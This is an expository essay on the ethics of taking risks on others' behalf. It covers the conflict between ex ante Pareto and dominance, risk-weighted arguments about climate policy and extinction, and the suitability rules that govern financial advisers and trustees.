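A single choice by a health minister can put many people at risk. Thoma argues in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that anyone who favours deference to one principal is plausibly also committed to ex ante Pareto, the principle that if everyone affected prefers one gamble to another before the result is known, the agent should prefer it too. If an agent should give Afryea the gamble she prefers and Beom-seok the gamble he prefers, it is hard to see how giving both of them what they prefer could be a mistake.

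But Mogensen describes a lottery in which this principle conflicts with another that seems just as obvious, that an agent should choose whatever is sure to turn out better.

### A lottery for two people

Afryea and Beom-seok are equally wealthy, benefit equally from money and have the same risk function, r(p) = p². An agent must choose one of two gambles for them, and a draw from a hundred numbered tickets will decide what each gets.

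| Gamble | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| E | Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| F | Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| F | Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Each of them faces one of the two Allais choices, and F gives each the option that most people prefer.

With the same utilities as before (0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes), Afryea values E at 0.9901 and F at 1, while Beom-seok values E at 0.0121 and F at 0.02. Both prefer F, so an agent who accepts ex ante Pareto must choose it.

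E and F have identical outcomes on tickets 1 to 89. On tickets 90 to 99, both gambles give one person $5 million and the other $1 million, and on ticket 100 both give one person $1 million and the other nothing. On these tickets, E and F differ only in who gets which amount. An impartial agent therefore has no reason to prefer F's outcome to E's, whichever ticket comes up.

Add 0.001 to each person's payoff in E. E is now worth 0.9911 to Afryea and 0.0131 to Beom-seok, so both still prefer F. But on every ticket the two of them together would get 0.002 more from E. The agent knows before the draw that E will turn out better, and that both people want F. (Any bonus below 0.0079 each would have the same effect.)

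Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a similar example and then suppose that a third person would have to bear some burden for the policy the other two prefer. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify the burden to that person, since that policy has the same chances of producing the same pattern of benefits as the alternative.

The conflict arises because an agent can account for risk before or after adding across people. She can calculate what each gamble is worth to each person and add up the results, or she can add up the two people's payoffs on each ticket and then apply the risk function to the totals, which are 1 on ninety tickets and 3 on the other ten.

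| Method | Gamble E (without the bonus) | Gamble F |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weight each person's prospects, then add | 1.0022 | 1.02 |
| Add the payoffs, then risk-weight the total | 1.02 | 1.02 |

If r(p) = p, both methods give 1.2 for both gambles. Mogensen notes that for risk-neutral choosers the order never matters, as long as the same people exist whatever happens and there is one agreed set of probabilities. With any other risk function, the order can matter.

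### Blessenohl's theorem

Simon Blessenohl proved in 2020 that the conflict extends well beyond Buchak's formula. According to Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the theorem requires only a pair of options that two people rank in opposite ways.

Suppose Ann prefers gamble X to gamble Y, and Bob prefers Y to X. An agent could give X to Ann and Y to Bob, which is what both want, or give Y to Ann and X to Bob. However the gambles turn out, the two arrangements differ only in who gets which payoff. If the agent adds a bonus to the unwanted arrangement that is too small to change either person's preference, that arrangement is sure to turn out better.

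Pettigrew gives an example with a fair coin. Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse, with r(p) = p^1.4.

| Option | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann | 12 | −8 |
| A | Bob | 0 | 0 |
| A | Total | 12 | −8 |
| B | Ann | 1 | 1 |
| B | Bob | 12 | −8 |
| B | Total | 13 | −7 |

Ann values the gamble at 2, so she prefers it to a sure 1. Bob values it at about −0.42, so he prefers a sure 0. Both therefore prefer A, but B's total is higher by 1 whichever way the coin lands.

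The argument needs three assumptions besides this difference between the two people. The agent must respect ex ante Pareto. She must prefer a gamble that is sure to have the better outcome (a dominance principle). And she must be impartial, so that swapping two people's payoffs makes an outcome neither better nor worse, which requires that she can compare one person's gains with another's. The argument does not depend on any particular theory of risk. Ann and Bob could both maximise expected utility with differently curved utility functions, or they could share the same attitude to risk and rationally disagree about the odds.

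Someone who accepts rational permissiveness can hardly deny that people like Ann and Bob exist, so she must give up one of the other assumptions. Mogensen's lottery shows that the problem can arise even when people have the same risk function. Afryea and Beom-seok share one, and their conflict arises because it allows the Allais choices.

Thoma adds that Blessenohl's conflicts arise even where the standard arguments against ex ante Pareto do not apply. One common reason to overrule a unanimous preference is that it would lead to a more unequal result, but in the lottery, E and F produce the same amount of inequality on every ticket. This makes the lottery a cleaner test than the example in Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* in which Asa and Bea can either have 2 units each for certain or take a gamble that will give one of them 5 and the other nothing. Both are risk-averse and prefer the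 sure 2, although the gamble would certainly produce a higher total. An agent could side with them because she dislikes inequality, without deferring to anyone's attitude to risk.

### Ways out of the conflict

An agent could stop deferring when she chooses for groups. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most promising response is to deny that people's preferences about risk reflect their best interests, at least if those preferences follow Buchak's theory. Afryea and Beom-seok would then both prefer F even though it would not be better for either of them. This fits Thoma's conclusion that the welfare argument for deference fails if risk attitudes are instrumental.

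It does not answer the case for deferring out of respect for people's autonomy. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that legal proxies and elected representatives may have to take other people's risk attitudes into account. But this exception is large, because many people who make risky choices for whole populations are elected representatives or work for them.

Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat (2021) propose a different restriction. According to Thoma, they combine ex ante Pareto with a weaker dominance principle, on which an agent should not choose an option if another is certain to produce both a higher total and a more equal distribution. They argue that an agent can satisfy both principles only by using a single risk attitude for everybody, and that this attitude must be risk-neutral or risk-averse.

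An example shows why it cannot be risk-seeking. Suppose two people both have r(p) = √p, and a coin toss will give one of them 10 units and the other nothing. Each values the toss at about 7.07 units, so each would prefer it to a certain 6 units, even though giving both people 6 units would produce a higher total and leave them equal.

However, a shared aversion to risk does not always remove the conflict. In Mogensen's lottery, suppose the bonus of 0.001 goes only to whoever is worse off on each ticket. E then has a higher total and a smaller gap between the two people on every ticket, but both still prefer F. The conflict disappears if everyone's caution comes from the same concave utility function, such as the square root. The agent can then add up everyone's expected utilities, which respects unanimous preferences and favours any distribution with a higher total and a smaller gap. But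 this requires expected utility theory, which Buchak rejected partly because it cannot represent the Allais choices.

The restriction also settles the conflict by stipulation. An agent who assigns Afryea and Beom-seok a risk attitude they don't have can respect the preferences they would have had with that attitude, but they still prefer F. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat acknowledge that a duty to defer to known risk attitudes could undermine their argument.

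Scharding proposed judging public risks by the population's average attitude and argued that honouring each person's own would be unworkable. In Pettigrew's example, Ann's and Bob's average r(0.5) is about 0.44, which makes the gamble worth about 0.79. Option A is then worth 0.79 in total and B is worth 1.79, so the agent chooses B against the wishes of both. In Mogensen's lottery, the average attitude is p², and the agent's choice depends on whether she applies it to each person's prospects or to the total. Averaging is a fair way to settle on one attitude when people disagree, but it does not reconcile ex ante Pareto with dominance.

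The remaining option is to accept the conflict and decide which principle should give way. Mogensen thinks that respect for people's risk attitudes requires F. He points out that an agent who strictly prefers F cannot be a consequentialist, who chooses only by the value of outcomes, because F's outcomes are no better than E's on any ticket. Pettigrew takes the opposite side. He argues that any plausible decision theory, including the expected utility theory his opponents favour, will choose B over A if the total is what matters. A theory of risk-averse moral choice is therefore no worse than its rivals for overriding Ann and Bob.

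When the prizes are money, the people can sometimes remove the conflict. If the agent chooses E with the bonus for both, Afryea and Beom-seok can agree before the draw to exchange their winnings on tickets 90 to 100. Each then has the same prospects as under F, plus 0.001. The agent can therefore choose the gamble that is sure to be better and leave the exchange to them. This doesn't work if the prizes are years of life, because they can't exchange those.

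### Quality-adjusted life-years

Many health agencies have in effect already taken a side on whether to defer to people's risk attitudes. Thoma distinguishes two ways analysts can allow for risk when weighing a policy's costs and benefits. They can measure people's preferences between the gambles the policy would expose them to, which is a form of deference. Or they can measure how much people value the possible outcomes when no risk is involved, and then choose the policy with the highest expected value.

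Health economists often use quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) in the second way. In a time trade-off, for example, an interviewer might ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a certain condition. If the answer is eight, each year in that condition counts as 0.8. Because the question involves no gamble, the answer doesn't show the person's attitude to risk. An agency that maximises expected QALYs then treats her as risk-neutral, whatever her actual attitude. Thoma makes the same point about analysts who maximise expected scores on surveys of subjective well-being. Of her three views, both practices apply the required view, with risk neutrality as the standard.

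Suppose an agency can fund only one of the two treatments in Thoma's main example, one with a certain loss of 2 years and one with a 10% chance of losing 18. It will fund the risky treatment, even if all its patients have r(p) = p² and would strongly dislike the choice. With enough patients and independent risks, that treatment is almost certain to result in fewer years lost in total than the other, so deference and dominance nearly conflict in an ordinary budget decision.

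The case differs from the lottery in that the risky treatment leaves about a tenth of the patients far worse off than the rest. An agency that cared about equality could fund the safe treatment for that reason, without asking anyone about risk.

Measuring QALYs with the standard gamble, which is popular in theory but less common in practice, mixes patients' risk attitudes with the value they place on health. If a cautious patient's answers score a condition at 0.9 when she values it at only 0.81, the agency will rate ten years in that condition at 9 QALYs and prefer them to 8.5 years in full health. She would prefer the healthy years, and her caution shouldn't affect the choice because neither option involves risk. An agency that wanted to defer to patients' risk attitudes would have to measure them separately from the value of health.

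Whether agencies ought to do so depends partly on whether the state's duty to stay neutral between conceptions of a good life also covers different ways of pursuing one, a question Thoma raises. A patient's treatment can follow her own attitude to risk, but spending from a shared budget has to follow a common rule. Risk neutrality is no more neutral between citizens than any other attitude, but it has the advantages of avoiding the conflict between the two orders of aggregation and usually producing more health.

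### Buchak on climate change

A health agency could survey its patients about risk, but nobody can survey the people who will live with the results of today's climate policy. Buchak applied her risk principle to these future people in a 2019 article. As Mogensen sets out the argument, we do not know their attitudes to risk, so the cautious default applies to each of them. Buchak then claims that any reasonable way of combining many people's interests will support a very cautious choice whenever a decision's largest effects fall on a large group of future people. She concludes that climate policy should be close to what people usually take the precautionary principle to recommend.

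The size of the effect depends on the risk function. Suppose that without strict limits on emissions, there is a 10% chance that everyone in a future generation will lose 10 units of well-being. The limits would remove this risk, but each person would certainly lose 2 units. The expected loss without the limits is 1 unit per person, so a risk-neutral agent would reject the limits. Under the curve used earlier for Buchak's default, r(p) = p^2.585, r(0.9) is about 0.76. The risk is then as bad as a certain loss of about 2.4 units, so an agent using the default would impose the limits.

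In this simple case everyone gains or loses together, so it does not matter whether the agent applies the risk function to each person or to the total. Buchak's claim about aggregation is safest for risks of this kind, and less safe when a policy would help some future people and harm others, as in the lottery, or when it affects who will be born.

### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew draws a more alarming conclusion from similar premises. He challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent global priority is to secure a long and good future for humanity. Longtermists usually argue that doing so has the highest expected value. Pettigrew accepts their account of value for the sake of argument and asks what follows if moral choice should be risk-averse.

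He imagines a donor who can keep her money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. One unit of utility is one year of an extraordinarily happy human life. He considers four possible futures, and the last column of the table shows the weight each gets in a risk-weighted calculation with r(p) = p^1.5.

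| Future | Utility | Probability if she keeps the money | Weight with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Middling: long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

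A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. A gift to the Happy Future Fund has an expected utility equal to about a billion extraordinarily happy years. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children for certain, which would add about seven thousand years of ordinary life.

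With r(p) = p^1.5 the order reverses. The long miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the long happy one, but now has nearly five times its weight. A gift to the Happy Future Fund makes both futures more likely, and is about 9 million units worse than keeping the money, while a gift to the Quiet End Foundation is better than keeping it by about the same amount. Pettigrew considers this attitude only moderately risk-averse. Someone with it would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird or none as much as seeing about 35 for certain.

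The argument so far applies only to risk-averse donors. To extend it to all donors, Pettigrew revises Buchak's principle. In his example, a climber leading a group of eight up a mountain reaches a dangerous section and cannot consult the others. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, so he proposes that when a choice might harm people, an agent should use a weighted average of their risk attitudes that gives the cautious ones extra weight. Unlike Buchak's default, this average can allow some risks that a minority would refuse. For instance, he thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are too risk-averse to want them. But most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be so too. The average could therefore be cautious enough that even a donor who loves risk should give to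 the Quiet End Foundation.

He is agnostic about what to conclude from this result and does not urge anyone to act on it. He expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject the longtermists' theory of value or their consequentialism.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climber's case differently. She may simply have a duty not to expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon knows nothing about the patient's general attitude to risk, and why we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew needs a special clause to exclude such harmless gambles, which their explanation makes unnecessary.

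Even a very cautious donor could do better than the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that she work directly to prevent things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from misery to a middling or happy future than to shift the same amount to extinction. In Pettigrew's model, the Quiet End Foundation reduces the chance of the long miserable future by only about one in a trillion, so a charity that shifted the same probability from misery to a middling future would be better. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that humanity could die out voluntarily, since everyone would have to cooperate, and other ways of causing extinction might make great suffering more likely.

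### Attitudes to very small probabilities

Pettigrew shows that his result holds under many changes to the numbers. It holds for any prior probability of extinction if r(p) = p^1.5, and it still holds if the long happy future is up to two and a half times as valuable. The result is less stable if the charities also improve the quality of whatever future there is. For someone with r(p) = p^1.5, even a modest improvement makes the Happy Future Fund better, while for someone with r(p) = p² the improvement would have to be very large.

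All these tests use power functions, which give extremely little weight to unlikely good outcomes. Suppose a person's risk function instead consists of two straight lines, rising from 0 to 1/6 as p goes from 0 to ½, then more steeply to 1 as p goes from ½ to 1. She is close to Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, and on a coin toss she is much more cautious than someone with r(p) = p^1.5. But she gives the long happy future a weight of 1 in 300,000 and the long miserable one 1 in 6 million. Happiness then outweighs misery by twenty to one, so she should support the Happy Future Fund.

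The argument therefore depends on how people weigh chances of one in 100,000 or less, which we can't infer from their caution about coin tosses and birdwatching trips. If Buchak is right that people typically give extra weight to the very best outcomes as well as the very worst, the average of their actual attitudes might differ from Pettigrew's curve where his model is most sensitive. Pettigrew may still be right that some reasonable attitudes favour extinction in his model, but it is much less clear that a fair average would.

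### People who may never exist

Mogensen's more basic objection is that if we respect people's risk attitudes, we should apply them to each person's prospects and then combine the results. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare first and then applies a group attitude to the total. But Mogensen's method doesn't work for most future people, because they will exist in only some of the possible outcomes.

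To find the risk-weighted value of a gamble for Csaba, an agent needs to know his welfare in each outcome. If he doesn't exist in one of them, he has no level of welfare there, so the gamble has no risk-weighted value for him that the agent could add to other people's. Some philosophers give non-existence a welfare level of zero. Mogensen finds this incredible because he thinks someone who doesn't exist can't have a level of welfare, just as they can't have a height or a weight.

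An agent who maximises expected total welfare avoids the difficulty because she can add up the welfare of whoever exists in each outcome and take the expectation of those totals. In principle, a risk-averse agent could do the same with a risk-weighted total, but this is the method that overrides Afryea and Beom-seok.

Mogensen considers whether an agent could deal with the problem in two stages. She would first work out what a gamble is worth to each person, assuming a particular population exists, and add up the results. She would then apply the risk function again to her uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen tests this with an example by Timothy Luke Williamson, in which three states are equally likely and everyone has r(p) = p². A dash means the person never exists.

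| Gamble | Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| G | Beom-seok | — | 0 | 10 |
| G | Csaba | 0 | 0 | — |
| H | Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| H | Beom-seok | — | 0 | 10 |
| H | Csaba | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gamble H differs from gamble G only in that Csaba exists in state 3 and has a life worth living. Under G, each state has a different population, so the agent uses the totals of 4, 10 and 10. G is worth 4 + r(2/3) × 6, or about 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so she treats them as one event in which everyone faces an even chance. Afryea's and Beom-seok's prospects are worth 2.5 each and Csaba's are worth 0.25, for a total of 5.25. H is therefore worth 4 + r(2/3) × 1.25, or about 4.56. The method ranks H well below G, although H only adds a good life. It goes wrong because it applies the risk function twice under H and only once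 under G.

The agent could instead consider only the risk attitudes of people who will exist whatever she does, and treat her effects on everyone else as a separate, more impersonal part of morality. Mogensen thinks this is perfectly reasonable, but it makes respect for people's risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the distant future.

Knowing what future people's attitudes will be would not help either, because our choices can affect those attitudes. In an example by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who will be timid and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or she can have a different child in her stable thirties, who will be bold and certain of a satisfactory life. The timid child's attitude favours waiting and the bold child's favours the earlier gamble, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she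 should have made the other choice.

A natural remedy is to judge each option by the risk attitude of the child who would exist under it, but this can lead a parent to choose a worse life for her child. Suppose she can live in a suburb, where her child would be timid and have an even chance of 11 or 1 units of welfare, or in the city, where the child would be bold and have an even chance of 10 or 0. If r(0.5) is 0.25 for the timid child and 0.7 for the bold one, the suburb is worth 3.5 and the city is worth 7. Under this remedy, she should move to the city, although the child there would be worse off in both the good case and the bad one.

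A required view avoids both puzzles, because an agent who uses one fixed attitude for everybody does not need to know which child will exist. A permissive view also avoids them if the mother uses her own attitude throughout. Buchak's default for people whose attitudes are unknown avoids them too, but only until the agent learns what the children would be like and begins to defer to them.

### Pettigrew's reply

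In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew answered an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper. He argues that an agent has to justify only her risk attitude to each person her choice affects, not the choice itself. Utilitarianism determines which outcomes are best, but if many risk attitudes are rational, it does not determine which one to use in pursuing them. The people affected can settle this without adding anything to the utilitarian's theory of value. He compares this with a case in which Asa and Bea have the same evidence but rationally disagree about the chance that share prices will rise. An agent choosing for them needs some probability, and using one she can justify to both does not change what she counts as a good outcome.

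If Asa and Bea complain that the agent chose a gamble they both reject, she can reply that they were thinking about a different decision from hers. Each of them considered only her own utility, while the agent considered the total. Pettigrew finds it surprising that the choice based on the total can differ from the one each person would make for herself, but thinks we have to accept this if rationality is permissive.

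The reply also solves part of the problem posed by people who may never exist. Total welfare has a value in each outcome even when the population varies, so an agent can apply a risk function to it. She still has to decide whose attitudes to include in the average when her choice affects who will exist. Pettigrew's partial answer, in a paper on extinction, is that she should reject a risky option if she would reject it on behalf of each possible population separately.

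Mogensen, in the published version of his paper, is not persuaded. Afryea and Beom-seok's attitude to risk makes no difference to an agent who chooses E for them, even if she tells them she used it, because E and F tie under that attitude and would tie under any other. He also argues that any duty to use other people's risk attitudes must come from an ideal of respect, which a strict consequentialist does not accept as a source of reasons. He thinks that if respect for risk attitudes does lead us to favour extinction, it may do so only for those of us who reject consequentialism.

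In fairness to Pettigrew, the lottery with its bonus is a special case in which E is better for the total on every ticket. In his model of extinction the total is at risk, so the attitude the agent uses does affect what she should do. But this risk is unlike any in Afryea's or Beom-seok's own life. The long happy future and the long miserable one would contain different people, apart from some already alive, so hardly anyone faces a gamble between the two. A person's risk attitude describes how she weighs good and bad luck for herself, and it is not obvious why an agent should use it to weigh the happiness of some possible people against the misery of others. Buchak's veil of ignorance offers a way to connect the two, since a chooser behind it treats other people's positions as outcomes she might face herself. But if one of those outcomes is never existing, she would first have to decide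 what level of welfare to assign to it.

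## The financial adviser and the investor

Financial advisers take risks with other people's money, so legislators have had to decide how far an adviser must follow his client's attitude to risk. Some advisers only recommend investments and leave the decision to the client. Others manage her portfolio and buy and sell without asking her each time, which makes them agents in Thoma's sense. According to the *Final Report* (2022) of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, EU law requires both a firm's recommendations and the investment decisions it makes on a client's behalf to be suitable for her.

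### What advisers must find out and do

In the United States, an investment adviser is a fiduciary, so he must not put his own interests ahead of his client's. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2019) interprets this duty as requiring him "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". He must ask a retail client about her finances, investment experience, financial sophistication and goals, and generally ask again if her circumstances change. He must then reasonably believe that his advice is in her best interest. The SEC says this would involve considering, for example, whether he recommends investments only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks" and for whom the possible benefits may justify those risks. Automated advisers have the same duty.

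A client's goals are distinct from her attitude to risk. If risk attitudes are merely instrumental, as Buchak holds, an adviser could adopt all of a client's goals and still pursue them more boldly than she would. The SEC's reference to what she is willing to tolerate partly prevents this, because a cautious client's attitude can then rule out an investment that would serve her goals well on average.

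The word "can" adds a condition that doesn't depend on her attitude. Suppose Dora would happily gamble with her savings but would lose her home if they fell by a fifth, while Ed could easily afford such a loss but would hate it. A volatile fund is unsuitable for both. An adviser who deferred completely would buy it for Dora, as long as she understood how bad losing her home would be. The rule therefore defers to Ed, but for Dora it resembles a required view, since it limits how much risk the adviser may take whatever Dora's attitude.

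The rule is also asymmetric, because a cautious client's attitude counts against a risky investment, while a bold client's attitude only helps to permit one. The SEC says an adviser might be acting consistently with his duty if he put an experienced client with a high risk tolerance into a private equity fund with higher fees, provided the fund suited her portfolio as a whole. It also says that when he considers penny stocks for a retail client, he should examine especially carefully whether they fall within her risk tolerance and objectives. This asymmetry resembles Bovens's view, on which an agent may depart from the principal's attitude only by being more cautious. But the adviser's freedom to be cautious is limited. He would struggle to show that he was serving a bold client's goals if he left her retirement savings in a bank account for thirty years.

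American brokers must follow a separate rule, *Regulation best interest* (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as of August 2026). A broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers, and that it is in this customer's best interest given her investment profile, which includes her risk tolerance, time horizon and need for ready cash. Any series of trades he recommends must not be excessive when taken together. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* gives the staff's view that he should also consider reasonably available alternatives.

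The requirement that a recommendation could suit at least some customers is a little like Buchak's restriction to reasonable risk attitudes. A broker may not recommend a product so bad that no customer should hold it, even to someone who loves risk. But the regulation does not specify how risk-seeking a customer can be before her attitude stops counting.

European rules separate the client's attitude from her resources more clearly. Under the provisions headed *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, which the UK has kept in amended form, a firm must establish that the client can bear the risks financially. It must also find out, where relevant, how long she wants to hold the investment, what it is for, and what her "preferences regarding risk taking" are. The European Commission has since added her sustainability preferences to the assessment, so a firm must also learn about some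 of her values.

These questions could distinguish Buchak's Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket, from Bob, who wants to be sure of having something. Asking what the money is for would reveal Alice's need, and asking about risk preferences would reveal Bob's caution. A firm that combined all the answers into a single risk score would lose this distinction.

In June 2026, EU member states endorsed the final text of the Retail Investment Strategy, a planned reform of the rules for retail investors. EFAMA, an association of fund managers, reports the endorsement in *EU Member States endorse Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) and complains that the reform will do too little to encourage Europeans to invest. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, expects formal adoption no earlier than the last quarter of 2026, with most changes applying from about the second quarter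 of 2029.

The standard for trustees is further from the deferential view. Most US states have enacted a version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law from 1994. It requires a trustee to invest as a prudent investor would in view of the trust's purposes, terms and other circumstances, using reasonable care, skill and caution. The official commentary attributes a lower risk tolerance to a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means than to one that accumulates money for a rich young heir. This difference comes from the beneficiaries' circumstances. If the widow loved risk, that alone would not entitle the trustee to gamble with money she needs to live on.

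A trustee's duty therefore resembles a required view in which the degree of caution varies from trust to trust. It also allows deference to someone other than the beneficiary, because the person who sets up a trust can change the standard in its terms. For example, if a father sets up a trust for his daughter, his attitude to risk may still determine how the money she lives on is invested after he dies.

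### Declining a reckless plan

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all her savings into cryptocurrency, but he does not have to help her do it. They treat an adviser's freedom to refuse as a reason to take seriously the permissive view, which lets an agent give some weight to its own attitude to risk.

However, an adviser who declines is refusing to choose for the client, not choosing for her with his own risk attitude, and she can go to someone else. A defender of deference can accept such a refusal, because deference concerns how an agent should choose once he has agreed to do so.

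The adviser must sometimes refuse to recommend an investment that the client wants. *Transactions on unsuitable products* (2016), part of an EU question-and-answer document, states that even when a client wants to go ahead with an unsuitable investment, a firm giving advice may recommend only what fits her risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. If the cryptocurrency plan would expose the investor to losses she could not bear, her adviser must not recommend it, however much she likes the risk.

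### Fear of losses now and of poverty later

Deference is harder when a client's attitudes conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an investor who is averse to short-term risk, so she prefers certificates of deposit (fixed-term savings accounts) to shares. She is also averse to risk about how much money she will have at retirement. If she always makes the safe choice, she will very probably end up with much less than if she had held some riskier investments. An adviser who defers to her aversion to short-term risk may therefore leave her with the poor retirement she fears.

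The conflict can arise even if her risk function never changes. Suppose she will retire in thirty years, every dollar matters equally to her, and her risk function is r(p) = p². She can put her savings in an account that pays 2% a year or in a share fund. Each year the fund has an even chance of gaining 25% or losing 10%, independently of other years. Under Buchak's rule, one year in the fund is worth −10% + 0.25 × 35% = −1.25%, so she prefers the account. If she makes the same choice every year, she will retire with about 1.8 times her original savings (1.02³⁰).

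The same risk function can also be applied to her wealth at retirement. The fund does better than the account if it rises in at least 12 of the 30 years, and the probability of this is about 90%. In the median case it rises in 15 of them and multiplies her savings by (1.25 × 0.9)¹⁵, or about 5.9. The risk-weighted value of 30 years in the fund is about 4.6 times her savings. By her own attitude to risk, she should stay in the fund for all 30 years, although she would refuse each year on its own.

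An adviser told to use her risk attitude must still decide which of these gambles to apply it to. If she dislikes short-term losses only because they threaten her retirement, he has a good case for considering the thirty years together, since her caution from year to year works against the retirement it is meant to protect. If she minds the losses themselves, she would typically have to go through about fifteen of them, and a richer retirement may not be worth that to her.

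The adviser also has to consider how the investor would react to a loss. If she would panic and sell after two bad years, she wouldn't get the fund's long-run return. A steadier portfolio that she would keep might leave her with more. The adviser could therefore have a reason to accommodate her fear even if he cared only about her wealth at retirement.

The American rules do not specify which attitude should prevail. Regulation Best Interest lists risk tolerance, time horizon, investment objectives and liquidity needs without ranking them. The SEC's guidance for advisers supports the broader view to some extent, because it requires an adviser to judge each investment in the context of the client's whole portfolio and her objectives. For example, derivatives may be in a conservative client's best interest if they protect her portfolio against changes in interest rates, although she should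 probably avoid purely speculative ones. An adviser who judged each holding separately might reject both.

### Choosing from a menu

Financial advisers do not usually give clients full control over individual investments. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an arrangement in which experts put together a few portfolios and the client picks one. Their example comes from the US broker Charles Schwab, which published the hypothetical performance of three portfolios from 1970 to 2014.

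| Portfolio | Stocks | Bonds | Cash | Return per year | Volatility (standard deviation) | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 50% | 20% | 8.1% | 9.1% | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | 30% | 10% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | 15% | 5% | 10.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% |

The gap between 8.1% and 10.0% compounds into a large difference over 45 years, with $10,000 growing to about $333,000 at the lower rate and about $729,000 at the higher. (Schwab's own totals, $389,519 and $892,028, are too high for 45 years at these rates and would fit about 47.) But larger losses are also harder to recover from. A portfolio that has lost 44.4% must gain about 80% to recover, compared with about 16% after a loss of 14.0%.

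The menu combines elements of the three views. The experts decide which risk attitudes to cater for, and they do not offer an all-stock or all-bond portfolio. Within those limits, the client chooses according to her own attitude. The adviser does not have to estimate her risk function, and if the portfolio does badly he can point out that she chose it. Her choice is the kind of consent that Buchak's argument about possible future selves seemed to require.

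But the menu leaves the client to resolve the conflict between her two fears, and Schwab's table helps her more with one than the other. She can use the volatility and maximum loss figures to judge how much each portfolio might fluctuate along the way, but the table gives only one final sum for each, so she can't see how likely each is to leave her poor at retirement. She may choose the conservative portfolio if she concentrates on the maximum losses, or the aggressive one if she concentrates on the final sums. The table also covers a single historical period, in which the most aggressive portfolio did best. The experts who choose the portfolios and the figures can therefore influence how much risk she takes.

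The SEC expects some firms to disclose that they will recommend only from a menu of their affiliates' products. The disclosure warns the client about a conflict of interest, but it doesn't help her if every portfolio on the menu is too risky for her. In that case, her adviser would still owe her advice in her best interest.

### What people do when they choose for others

Most experiments on choosing for others do not involve professional advisers, but they show how people behave when nobody tells them whose risk attitude to use. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis found shifts towards both caution and boldness. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, it also found that people's predictions of what others would choose have little relation to what they choose on those people's behalf. Someone who deferred to her best estimate would choose what she predicted.

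An earlier review by Pavel Atanasov, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*, covered 18 studies with 4,784 participants. Overall, people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves, by 0.15 standard deviations. If the choices follow a bell curve, a random choice for someone else is more cautious than a random choice for oneself about 54 times in 100. The difference rose to 0.33 standard deviations when losses were possible and disappeared when people could only gain.

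Atanasov suggests that people care more about avoiding blame for losses than about getting credit for gains. This motive resembles that of Bovens's planner, who can't let bad outcomes happen on his watch, but it is less flattering because avoiding blame benefits the agent. The review also found a difference of 0.33 where the chooser and the recipient had a reciprocal relationship, as an adviser and a client might, and 0.11 where they did not, but these two figures did not differ significantly.

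In *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?*, Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues (2005) report that people were less risk-averse when choosing for an anonymous stranger than when choosing for themselves. They were also less risk-averse than they believed the stranger to be.

In *Risk-taking on Behalf of Others* (2017), Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga asked 190 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway to make three decisions for themselves and the same three for someone else. The only decision involving real money was a choice among six options, each with an even chance of two payoffs in kroner (100 kroner was then about €14).

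| Option | Payoffs | Chose it for themselves | Chose it for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 for certain | 14.7% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 86 or 129 | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 71 or 157 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4 | 57 or 186 | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 43 or 214 | 30.0% | 18.4% |
| 6 | 7 or 250 | 20.5% | 25.3% |

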